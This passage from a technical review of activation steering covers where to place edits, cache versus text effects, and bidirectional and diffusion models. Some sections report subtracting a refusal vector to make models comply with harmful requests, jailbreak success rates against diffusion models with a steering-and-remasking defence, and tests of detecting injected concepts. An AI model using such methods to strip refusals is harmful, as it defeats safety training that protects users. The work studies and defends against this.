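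A given cosine similarity also means different things at different tokens. The template token just before the answer is the same in every chat. In the four models Reblitz-Richardson studied, its activations varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three models with published figures. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.26 (1/√15) in 15 dimensions and about 0.016 (1/64) in 4,096 dimensions. A similarity of 0.2 would therefore be unremarkable at the template token, although it would be far above the typical value in the larger space.

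This template token also shows that a token with little variation can be a good place to look. Like a question mark, it is the same each time, yet it clearly represents whether the model will refuse.

How much the harm and refusal directions differ depends on the layer and the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B they are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found no such overlap in a multilingual model, where the cosine between them did not exceed 0.10 in any layer. Harm became readable in that model's middle layers, and the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late ones. The two studies defined the refusal direction differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

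Models also differ in what the refusal decision depends on. Reblitz-Richardson found that it depended mainly on harm in OLMo 3 7B and on a wider range of moral content in Llama 3.1 8B. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive.

Because of this separation, changing the token from which a steering vector is extracted can change the concept it represents. Suppose a researcher extracts a refusal vector at the final prompt token and adds it at each token in turn. The last token of the request mainly represents harmfulness, so if the vector has little effect there, it may be the wrong vector for that token, and a harmfulness vector might have worked.

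### What a position sweep must include

A sweep should identify tokens by their role in the text, such as "last word of the request", and check how each model's tokenizer splits that text. It also has to cover all layers, because the best token can change from one layer to another. For example, testing only layer 20 of Gemma 3 27B would favour the last word of the line, while testing only layer 35 would favour the newline.

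A fair comparison of positions needs a separate vector and strength for each position, and preferably more than one kind of vector. In one of Jacopin's tests, replacing a single feature raised the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. The comparison also needs random vectors of equal length at every position, because some tokens respond strongly to almost any edit.

The sweep should score the next token separately from later text, because a combined score can't distinguish an edit that inserts a word from one that changes what the model writes several words later. It should also include edits to two or more tokens at once. If either of two tokens can supply the information, editing them one at a time can make both look unimportant.

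To support a general claim, the sweep must include several model families, more than one size in each, and tasks that depend on different parts of the prompt. Five prompt pairs were enough to show that Gemma 3 27B differs from Llama 3.1 70B, because the gap at the newline was so large. But they give only a rough estimate of the effect size, which ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs at the best layer.

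The researcher should then test the best-scoring position on new prompts, since the best of many results is partly luck. A sweep of six tokens in a 62-layer model covers 372 combinations of token and layer. If each had a true success rate of 5 percent and was tested on 100 samples, the highest measured rate would still be about 12 percent on average.

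## What carries an early edit forward

Steering only the final prompt token can affect how a model formats its answer hundreds of tokens later. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't show whether this happens because of a lasting internal change or because the answer's opening words changed, and the right place to steer depends partly on which it is.

### Two accounts of persistence

On the cache account, the edit changes the edited token's keys and values in the KV cache, and later tokens attend to them. On the text account, the edit changes the first words the model writes, and the model continues from them as it would if someone had typed them in.

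Both accounts involve the cache, because the model also stores keys and values for the new words. They differ on whether it matters that the model computed those entries under steering. To test this, one can give the opening of a steered answer to the unsteered model, which computes the cache from scratch, and let that model continue. If the text account is right, the continuation will show the behaviour just as strongly.

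The text account also predicts that steering has no lasting effect if it leaves the opening words unchanged. If the words do change, the effect may grow as the answer gets longer, because more of the context is in the new style. On the cache account, the effect persists even when the words stay the same. It may not show until a later token attends strongly to the altered entry, for example at the last line of a solution, and it may fade as attention is spread over more tokens.

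In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, the answer that began with "Due" slipped back into English. This fits the text account, since "Due" reads equally well as an English word. The altered cache entries were still available, but they were too weak to keep the answer in Italian.

### One word in place of a vector

Steering the last layer isolates the effect carried by the generated text, because an edit there doesn't change the cache and can affect later tokens only through the words the model produces.

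Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B that closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. They added the vector at every position, but across 1,000 problems the largest increases in probability were for "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt recovered three quarters of the gain, or 10 to 11 points of accuracy.

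The result was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and its cosine similarity with any single token was at most 0.12, compared with 0.37 for "To" in Qwen. It mainly promoted "Step" as the first word. Appending "Step" to the prompt also improved the unsteered model, and when the model always chose the most likely token, appending the word worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps, because it acts at every token.

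One word can therefore redirect a whole solution without any altered keys or values. Edits in lower layers may work differently. In Qwen, steering the last layer changed the final activations in a very different direction from steering any other layer (a cosine similarity of about 0.21), while the other layers' effects were much more alike (at least 0.75). The vector for the second-to-last layer also promoted "To", but it changed later words in the answer too, such as "solution" to "calculations".

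### Freezing attention in refusal steering

An edit in a lower layer can also reach later tokens through attention, either by changing the values they collect or by changing which tokens they attend to. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) separates these two effects in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It subtracts a difference-of-means refusal vector to make the models comply with 100 harmful requests, and adds the vector to make them refuse 100 harmless ones.

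The first test froze attention by running the model twice for every new token. The first run was unsteered. The second was steered but used the first run's attention weights in every layer, and its prediction became the next token. The steering vector could change what each token passed on but not how much attention it received. A second test froze the values instead. A third removed the vector's direct contribution to the values, and a fourth removed its direct contribution to the feed-forward blocks.

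The table gives the percentage of requests the models answered instead of refusing, as a range across the three models. The last column is the average loss of steering effect, in percentage points.

| Change to the steered run | Harmful requests, steered to comply | Harmless requests, steered to refuse | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–85 | 0–3 | – |
| Attention weights frozen | 70–74 | 3–14 | 8.83 |
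| Values frozen | 6–33 | 49–99 | 64.00 |
| Vector removed from values | 20–47 | 19–89 | 47.00 |
| Vector removed from feed-forward blocks | 9–57 | 29–62 | 45.17 |

The vector evidently works mainly by changing what tokens pass on, and much less by changing where attention goes. *Knowledge Packs* suggests the same, since its method steers by changing the stored values but not the keys. Changing only the middle third of the layers worked as well as changing all of them.

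However, the test may understate the role of attention weights after a brief edit. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every prompt and answer token. As the one-head derivation showed, the effect on the keys largely cancels in that case, but not when only one token receives the vector.

The frozen attention weights also came from an unsteered run over text that steering had already changed. If the answer began with "Sorry", the weights reflected that word. Freezing therefore removed the vector's direct influence on attention but kept any influence that came through the text.

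The experiments cover only refusal, at one layer per model. Torop and colleagues found that redirecting attention helped on multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is already in the prompt, so the balance may differ between tasks.

Neither test can distinguish the cache account from the text account, because both tests change the cache and the text together. The much larger loss from freezing the values seems to support the cache account, since freezing removes the altered values that later tokens would collect. But freezing also makes the model less likely to write the first word of a refusal. The effect would then fail under the text account too, because the words that should carry it never appear.

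### Copies elsewhere in the cache

The cache account is incomplete if it includes only the edited token. Tokens that attend to it store their own keys and values, which may preserve some of the information they took from it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, studied this with facts instead of steering vectors. They let a model process a whole history, then hid part of it so that the question and answer could no longer attend to it.

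In one history, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. A later update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. The historical question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records. After the researchers hide the old creator record, the model can still attend to the statement about Mignola's employer, but not to the link between Mignola and the character. The cache entries of later tokens are unchanged and were computed while that link was still visible.

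In another condition, the researchers recomputed those later entries with the record hidden. The table shows the percentage of 600 historical questions answered correctly.

| Model | Everything visible | Old records hidden | Hidden, later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 44.8 |

Hiding the source after later tokens had attended to it removed only a small part of its influence. Recomputing the later tokens' entries removed much more, so those entries must have held useful information from the source.

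This information was incomplete. In 80 of the 600 cases, the answer appeared only in a record that was then hidden. Hiding it lowered accuracy in these cases from 54–95 percent to 6–25 percent, even with the later entries intact. The later tokens seem to have preserved mostly which visible facts belonged together, and rarely a name that was no longer visible.

Zhou and colleagues also tried setting the source's keys, values or both to zero, which differs from hiding the source. A zero value adds nothing to a head's output but still takes up attention weight. A zero key gives a score of zero, which can be higher than the original, so the token may receive more attention. In seven of nine models, each kind of zeroing helped the correct answer more when the old fact was out of date than when it was still true. The source's own entries therefore still mattered, despite any copies elsewhere. No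 single kind of zeroing had this effect in all nine models while also preserving their other answers.

In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) found a more extreme case. Each prompt gave a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", and then the order's status. Li replaced the cached keys and values of the status with those for a different status and left the rest of the cache unchanged. The models mostly continued to act on the old status. Recomputing everything after the status restored the right decision. In three models, replacing the entries of the eight most influential later tokens achieved 74 to 79 percent of the full change, while replacing those of eight random ones achieved at most 3.5 percent. The influential tokens were often punctuation marks and line breaks.

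The two studies probably reach different results about the source because their questions differ. In Li's task, the model can apply the rule during prefill and store the decision at later tokens. The questions in the zeroing test are more directly about a fact, so the model is more likely to attend to the source again. Step-by-step reasoning has a similar effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing only the status entries never changed the decision when the model answered at once, but always changed it when the model reasoned first and attended to the status again.

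If steering vectors spread in the same way, an edit at an early prompt token could have more influence than its direct share of attention suggests, because later prompt tokens would hold partial copies of it. The earlier estimate, that one edited token among 500 gets 0.2 percent of the attention, would then understate the edit's influence. However, the edit must happen during prefill, because changing a stored entry afterwards does not update the copies. KV Cache Steering avoids this problem by editing the last prompt token, since no prompt tokens come after it.

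After an edit at the final prompt token, only answer tokens can hold copies of the edit, and they can do so even when it doesn't change which words they are. The first few answer tokens may therefore carry the effect both through the words themselves and through traces of the edit in their keys and values.

### The same words with a different cache

The simplest way to test the cache account is to keep the text fixed. *Latent Introspection* did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, steering the model only while it cached the first part of a conversation. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an edit, the altered cache raised the probability of answering "yes, a concept was injected" from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

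An altered cache can therefore influence later answers even when the text doesn't carry the effect, but whether it does depends heavily on the rest of the context. This is consistent with the cache account, in which altered entries have an effect only when a later token attends to them. It also means a test with only one kind of question could easily miss the effect.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) compare the effects of text and cache on a model's choice. The model visits two zones six times each and describes its experience there. The zones have meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers steer the model with a vector for positive or negative feelings during its visits to one zone only. They then switch off the steering and ask the model to choose which zone to continue in.

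The researchers measured the effect of the text by running the finished conversation through the unsteered model again and comparing the probabilities of the two zones. They measured the effect of the cache by comparing these results with those from the original cache, which contained the same words. In a second design, the model wrote every description without steering, and the researchers added the vector only when they rebuilt the cache.

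Both the written text and the cache carried the edit forward. Descriptions written under positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, even with a fresh cache. The altered cache had a further effect, which increased with steering strength and was close to zero on average for random vectors. The second design gave a cache effect of similar size, so the effect didn't depend on altered words. It was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma 3 27B.

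The effect also depended on training. In OLMo 2 32B, it was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The cache account may therefore hold for some models but not for others with the same attention mechanism.

This is the best available evidence that text and cache both carry an edit forward. But Berg and Kaiser steered six whole turns of each conversation, which leaves far more altered cache entries than an edit at one token. They also measured a choice between two names, not the style or content of a long answer.

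### An experiment with four conditions

The same approach would work for a brief edit. A researcher would generate two answers to each prompt, one with the final prompt token steered and one without steering, and keep the first ten tokens of each as the altered and original openings. The model would then process the prompt and one of the openings, either with or without the edit, and continue unsteered.

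| | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| **Original cache** | Baseline | Effect of the text alone |
| **Altered cache** | Effect of the cache alone | Ordinary brief steering |

The model has to recompute the opening's keys and values in every condition. If the researcher reused the steered run's keys and values in the top right condition, they could contain traces of the edit, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the effects of those traces to the text.

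In an invented example, 5 percent of continuations show the behaviour at baseline, 55 percent with only the altered opening text, 20 percent with only the altered cache, and 70 percent with both. The text adds 50 percentage points and the cache adds 15. Together they add 65, the sum of the two, so neither effect depends on the other. If both together reached 90 percent, the interaction would be 20 points.

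The score should count only the continuation. Otherwise, a refusal that begins with "Sorry" would count as a success for the text before the continuation begins. The experiment also needs random vectors with the same norm as the steering vector, and tasks where the two accounts might differ, such as refusal, a change of language and a format that appears only after the reasoning.

The result depends on the length of the opening, because a one-token opening gives the text little chance to change, while a fifty-token opening may already contain most of the behaviour. Repeating the test at several lengths would show whether the text gradually replaces the cache as the means of carrying the edit forward.

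Forcing an opening on the model can also produce a combination of steering and text that would rarely occur on its own. A model steered to refuse would seldom begin with "Sure, here is", so its reaction to those words may be weak evidence about ordinary steering. The researcher should record how probable each opening is under each cache and check whether the result holds for pairs in which both openings are plausible.

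A researcher could use an additional run to test whether the opening tokens' cache entries carry copies of the edit. After the model has processed the opening with the edit in place, the researcher replaces the final prompt token's keys and values with the unsteered ones. Any cache effect that remains must come from the opening tokens' entries.

### What the outcomes would mean for position

If the altered opening alone works as well as ordinary brief steering, the best position is wherever an edit most reliably produces the right first words. That favours editing at the final prompt token, which predicts the first answer token, and perhaps at the first few answer tokens too. A late layer could work as well as a middle one. Writing the opening for the model, as with "To" in Qwen, might be simpler than steering. Delaying the edit would do harm whenever the first words commit the model to a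 different response.

If the altered cache alone had a strong effect, the first word would matter less and attention would matter more. The best position would then be a token that later tokens attend to heavily, or one whose information many others copy. This could be an earlier prompt token. The edit would also need enough layers above it to spread. If the effect faded over a long answer, the researcher could renew it with occasional edits instead of steering every token.

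If the two effects add up, the final prompt token has an advantage, because a single edit there changes both the first prediction and the cache. If they interact strongly, the words and the cache have to match, so writing the opening by hand would be a poor substitute for steering. Editing a span of several tokens might then work better than editing one, since it makes the right opening more likely and leaves more altered entries in the cache.

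The behaviour could also appear in the opening but disappear from the continuation in all four conditions. Neither route would then carry the edit far enough, and the options would be to strengthen the edit or keep steering.

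## Causal and bidirectional models compared

The reasoning so far has assumed causal attention. In two kinds of model, every token can usually attend to every other. Encoders such as BERT turn a finished text into activations, which other software uses for classification or search. Masked diffusion language models write new text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Comparing these models with causal ones helps show which conclusions about position depend on the causal mask.

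### The rule of reach without a mask

With bidirectional attention and a fixed text, adding a vector at position i just after layer l can change the activations at every position, before or after i, because all tokens can attend to position i in layer l + 1. The only remaining limit is that the edit cannot affect the computations in layer l or earlier layers.

In a simplified example with four tokens, an edit adds 1 to the residual stream of token 2 along some direction. Each token attends equally to every token it can read, and each layer adds the average of what the token reads to its residual stream. The example ignores normalization, feed-forward blocks and changes in the attention weights. The table shows how much of the edit each token carries.

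| Attention | Layers after the edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Causal | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Bidirectional | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bidirectional | 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Token 1 never receives any of the edit with causal attention, while all three unedited tokens receive the same amount with bidirectional attention. If token 4 were edited instead, the other tokens would stay at zero with causal attention but would again carry 0.75 after two layers with bidirectional attention.

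The positions look interchangeable only because attention is equal in the example. Trained models attend to some tokens much more than others, so an edit still spreads better from some positions. The formula for what one head passes on applies to both causal and bidirectional models because it includes only the tokens that a position can attend to.

In a bidirectional model, activations can differ even before the first token that differs between two prompts, so a patching map has to cover the whole text. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) reports that in some diffusion models, directions taken from tokens before the user's message work about as well as those taken from tokens after it.

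### How masked diffusion models write

To train a masked diffusion model, one picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 at random and replaces each token of a text by a mask token with probability t. The model then predicts the original tokens from the text that remains. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) gives the loss as the average of

−(1/t) × (sum of log p(original token) over the masked positions)

The factor 1/t makes up for the smaller number of masks at low rates. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 masks about ten tokens, and the loss multiplies each one's term by ten.

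Generation starts from a row of masks, usually after a prompt. At each denoising step, the model predicts a token for every mask, keeps some and leaves the rest masked for the next step. An eight-token answer might take four steps, and the first two tokens to appear might be the third and the last. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that in standard masked diffusion, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in.

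A causal model generates tokens in order, so choosing which answer token to steer also determines when the edit happens. In a diffusion model, position and timing can be chosen separately. For example, one can steer the tenth position at the first denoising step, at the last step or at every step.

The effect of an edit at a position depends on whether that position is still masked. If it is, the edit can change the token the model writes there. Once the position is filled, the model's prediction there goes unused, and an edit can affect the text only through attention from other tokens. The same is true of early prompt tokens in a causal model. No position in a masked model corresponds to a causal model's final prompt token, because each mask predicts its own token.

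*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that a masked diffusion model also differs in how it samples, since it normally recomputes all its activations from the current tokens at every step. An edit at a single step therefore leaves no altered keys and values for later steps and can affect them only through the tokens the model wrote. Steering the prompt once, during prefill, has no exact counterpart, because one would have to repeat the edit at every step. Software that stores activations between steps to save time would be an exception.

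### When a topic or a sentiment forms

If the step is a separate choice, some steps may be better than others. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied this in four diffusion models: MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each), DREAM (7 billion) and LLaDA (8 billion). They used sparse autoencoders to find features for topic, sentiment and style, then recorded how the features grew as the models generated text.

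In the deepest MDLM layer studied, the topic features completed half of their growth after 2 percent of the steps, when almost all of the text was still masked, while the sentiment features took 23 percent. In LLaDA, by contrast, about 72 percent of the growth in sentiment came in the first eighth of the process, but only 27 to 35 percent of the growth in topic and style. In DREAM, all the growth came in the last quarter.

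These profiles show when a model comes to represent an attribute, but not when an edit can still change it, which is what matters for steering.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah nevertheless used the profiles to time their edits. They divided the process into eight blocks, steered at full strength in the block with the most growth, and steered the other blocks in proportion to their growth. For topic in MDLM, the first block has 71 percent of the growth, so a block with 7 percent would receive about a tenth of the full strength.

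A simple model supports the idea. Suppose steering at strength αₜ in step t shifts the attribute by sₜαₜ and does damage of ½cₜαₜ², where sₜ is the step's sensitivity and cₜ its damage coefficient. The least damaging way to achieve a given total shift is to make each αₜ proportional to sₜ/cₜ. For two steps with equal damage coefficients and sensitivities of 3 and 1, this means steering three times as strongly at the first, which shifts the attribute about 12 percent more than uniform steering for the same damage. If all the sensitivity were spread evenly over one eighth of the steps and the damage coefficients were equal, timed steering would achieve about 2.8 times the shift of uniform steering for the same damage.

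The calculation is sound, but the sensitivities and costs cannot be observed directly. Feature growth is a good substitute only if it tracks sensitivity and the cost varies little between steps. The paper calls these conditions plausible but does not verify them.

### Direct and indirect effects

The paper also distinguishes an edit's direct effect, on the token predicted at the edited position, from its indirect effect, on tokens at other positions through attention. The paper proves that direct effects occur only at masked positions, because a filled-in token can no longer change. Indirect effects can start at any position, including those already filled in.

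Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah assume that the direct effect is larger. They support this by reporting that masked tokens accounted for 55% to 80% of the feature activity for some attributes in the early and middle steps, but acknowledge that this does not prove the assumption. Most tokens are masked early in the process, so a high share is expected. Activity at a masked token can also influence its neighbours. Steering only the masked tokens in one run and only the filled-in tokens in another would test the assumption, but their method steers every position.

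### Timed and uniform steering

The table compares the two schedules' results, averaged over the three attributes. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the most control within a limit on damage. Control is a classifier's confidence, in percent, that the text shows the attribute. Fluency is a judge model's score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Control, uniform | Control, timed | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, uniform | Fluency, timed |
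|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5 | 89.1 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7 | 89.1 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0 | 84.8 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| DREAM | 99.5 | 98.8 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

Timed steering had the clearest benefit in MDLM, where it gave almost the same control as uniform steering and reduced perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7. Perplexity without steering was 46.0. In SEDD and LLaDA, timed steering produced more fluent text than uniform steering, but control was nine to ten points lower.

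Timed steering gave better text in 82.2 percent of comparisons when the researchers matched the methods for control, but it gave more control in only 46.7 percent when they matched them for quality. Ties may explain the lower second figure, since both methods reach the same ceiling at high strengths and the second count seems to include only outright wins.

The cost model also predicts that timing helps most with attributes that form in a short burst. In three of the four models, the three attributes ranked as predicted on the main quality measure. For MDLM and SEDD, however, that measure was perplexity, and the ranking did not hold for judged fluency.

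### Varying the strength along the text

*ILRR* (Avrahami and Nachmani, 2026) steers towards a reference text instead of along a fixed vector. At each step, the method masks the reference as heavily as the text being generated and runs both through the model. It averages the activations over neighbouring tokens, then moves the new text's activations towards the reference's. In LLaDA, this made at least 97.7 percent of short continuations positive, compared with 69.4 percent for the best competing method.

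Steering worked best in middle to late layers, and early steps were better than late ones. The test of steps used positive sentiment in LLaDA, the attribute that *Steering Without Breaking* reports as forming early in that model. The two studies agree where they overlap, but neither shows that early steps are best for every attribute.

Avrahami and Nachmani also varied the steering strength by position, which the other diffusion studies here did not. They tried several ways of doing this while using short references to make 512-token texts from MDLM more positive.

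| Strength along the text | Positive texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 72.0 | 142.4 |
| Concave parabola | 61.3 | 100.8 |
| Cosine wave | 50.0 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian | 33.7 | 77.4 |
| Exponential decay | 22.3 | 49.2 |
| Exponential | 18.0 | 53.0 |

They prefer the wave because constant steering makes the text much less natural. But the wave averages only half the full strength, so the fair comparison would be with constant steering at half strength, which the table doesn't include. The results may mostly show that less steering has less effect and does less damage.

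The two exponential shapes are more informative about position. Judging by their names, one concentrates the steering at the start of the text and the other at the end, yet they gave similar results. This is weak evidence that neither end matters more than the other, because both shapes applied so little steering.

Another test suggests that edits act partly where they are made. When the reference turned from positive to negative halfway through, the share of positive texts fell from 97.3 to 46.7 percent, and Avrahami and Nachmani report that the shift carried over into the new text. An edit can have most of its effect on nearby tokens even when it can reach every token in the next layer.

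### Steering masks and erasing tokens

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, steer only the masked positions. They aim to stop diffusion models from complying with harmful prompts designed to get past safety training. At each step, they use the activations of the filled-in tokens to estimate how harmful the text is, and set the steering strength to match. In LLaDA, the harmful signal was weak at first and grew stronger as the model wrote, so a fixed strength would have been too high early on or too low later.

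In successful attacks on LLaDA, 80 percent of the tokens that were above the risk threshold when the model filled them in were still above it 32 steps later. Steering cannot replace a filled-in token, so Lee and colleagues also mask some tokens again. After the model fills in the first 32 of 128 tokens, a classifier checks the text. If it detects a problem, the method masks those 32 tokens and 80 percent of the prompt, and the model fills them in under steering.

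They removed each part of the method in turn and tested it on LLaDA against an attack aimed specifically at diffusion models.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| Full method | 63.4 |
| Without steering | 73.5 |
| Without masking the prompt | 82.0 |
| Without the check | 84.0 |

The check triggers the erasing, so removing the check presumably leaves only the steering of masked positions. This version lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points, while erasing without steering lowered it by 12. The prompt and the filled-in tokens evidently kept influencing the masks through attention, which counts against assuming that direct effects always dominate. Herbster and colleagues found a similar result in causal models, where steering only the generated tokens left a malicious instruction largely in force.

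An early check worked better than a late one. Attacks succeeded 59.3 percent of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through, and 76 percent when it came at the end. The method also helped some models much more than others. Averaged over three attacks on one benchmark, it lowered the attack success rate from 41.4 to 22.7 percent in LLaDA but only from 18.5 to 17.3 percent in Dream.

### Evidence from encoders and protein models

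There is little evidence on which token positions to steer in encoders. The studies below trace, remove or restore information, but none compares the effects of adding a steering vector at different tokens.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri et al. (2022) studied how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. To predict "goes" in "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT has to carry the singular from "boy" to the mask. They removed number information from the activations and measured the effect on later layers and on the choice of verb. They found that the information moves from the noun to the masked verb between layers 3 and 8 of 12, mostly through other tokens. Causal models show a similar shift of information from a source token to the token where it is used. But English verbs usually follow their subjects, so a causal model could use this route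 too.

Search engines use encoders that read a query and a document together and score how well they match. The score comes from a classification token at the start of the input. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten et al., 2026) traced the flow of information in three such models, using attribution and ablation instead of patching. Information passed in both directions between the query and the document through most of the layers, then gathered in the query tokens and reached the classification token only in the last few layers.

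The query comes before the document, so much of this flow runs from later tokens to earlier ones, which a causal mask would prevent. The token from which the output is read can therefore be the first token. Patching gives a compatible result in a related kind of search model. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) showed that patching can link such a model's behaviour to particular tokens. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that information about how often a query word occurs passes to the classification token, most strongly at layer 5.

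mT5 combines a bidirectional encoder, which reads the input, with a decoder that writes the output. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, applied causal tracing to it. The last token of the subject mattered most, as it does in GPT models, but the first token mattered almost as much. The effect also extended through all the encoder layers instead of fading after the middle ones.

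The architecture could explain both differences. Without a causal mask, the first token of a name can attend to the tokens after it. Because the decoder attends to the encoder's final output, restoring a token in the top encoder layer can still help. The last token's small lead suggests that the mask is not the only reason that token matters.

Protein language models treat amino acids as tokens. In *Steering Protein Language Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) steered two bidirectional models, ESM2 and ESM3, and a causal one, ProLLaMA. They averaged over all tokens to extract vectors from the bidirectional models but used only the last token in the causal one. They added the vector at every token in all three models, so the study doesn't compare application positions.

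Steering towards heat resistance raised the predicted thermostability score from about 56 to 82 in ESM2 and from 55 to 82 in ESM3, which are both bidirectional, but only from 56 to 68 in ProLLaMA, which is causal. The attention mask may not explain the difference, because the bidirectional models are also smaller and rewrote existing proteins a tenth at a time, while ProLLaMA wrote new ones from a description of the protein family.

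To improve an existing protein, Huang and colleagues mask the amino acids whose activations align least with the steering vector, then let the steered model fill them in. This rule is similar to Contrastive Feature Projection in causal models, but it selects which tokens may change rather than which tokens receive the vector.

### Mask, generation and training

Diffusion models differ from causal models in more than their attention mask, so any difference in the best place to steer may not be due to the mask. The mask does determine which tokens an edit can affect within one forward pass and which tokens can hold information about the rest of the text. This also applies to encoders, which don't generate text.

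The special role of the final prompt token comes from next-token prediction, not from the causal mask. Early edits have an advantage in both kinds of model, probably because the tokens already written influence the rest, so this advantage may not depend on the mask either.

Training can make models differ even when their attention and generation are alike. LLaDA and DREAM are similar in size and both fill in masks with bidirectional attention, yet sentiment forms early in one and late in the other. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah suspect that DREAM's timing comes from its initial weights, which its developers took from a causal model. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, and their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. It therefore makes sense to measure the best step to steer for each model.

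One could isolate the effect of the attention mask by training two diffusion models on the same data in the same way, one with causal attention and one with bidirectional attention. One would then steer equal numbers of masked tokens at the start, middle and end of the answer, at an early and a late step, and tune the strength each time. If steering the start worked best only in the causal model, the advantage would come from how many later tokens can attend to the start. If it worked best in both models, the more likely cause would be how texts are organized, since an opening often sets the topic and tone of what follows.
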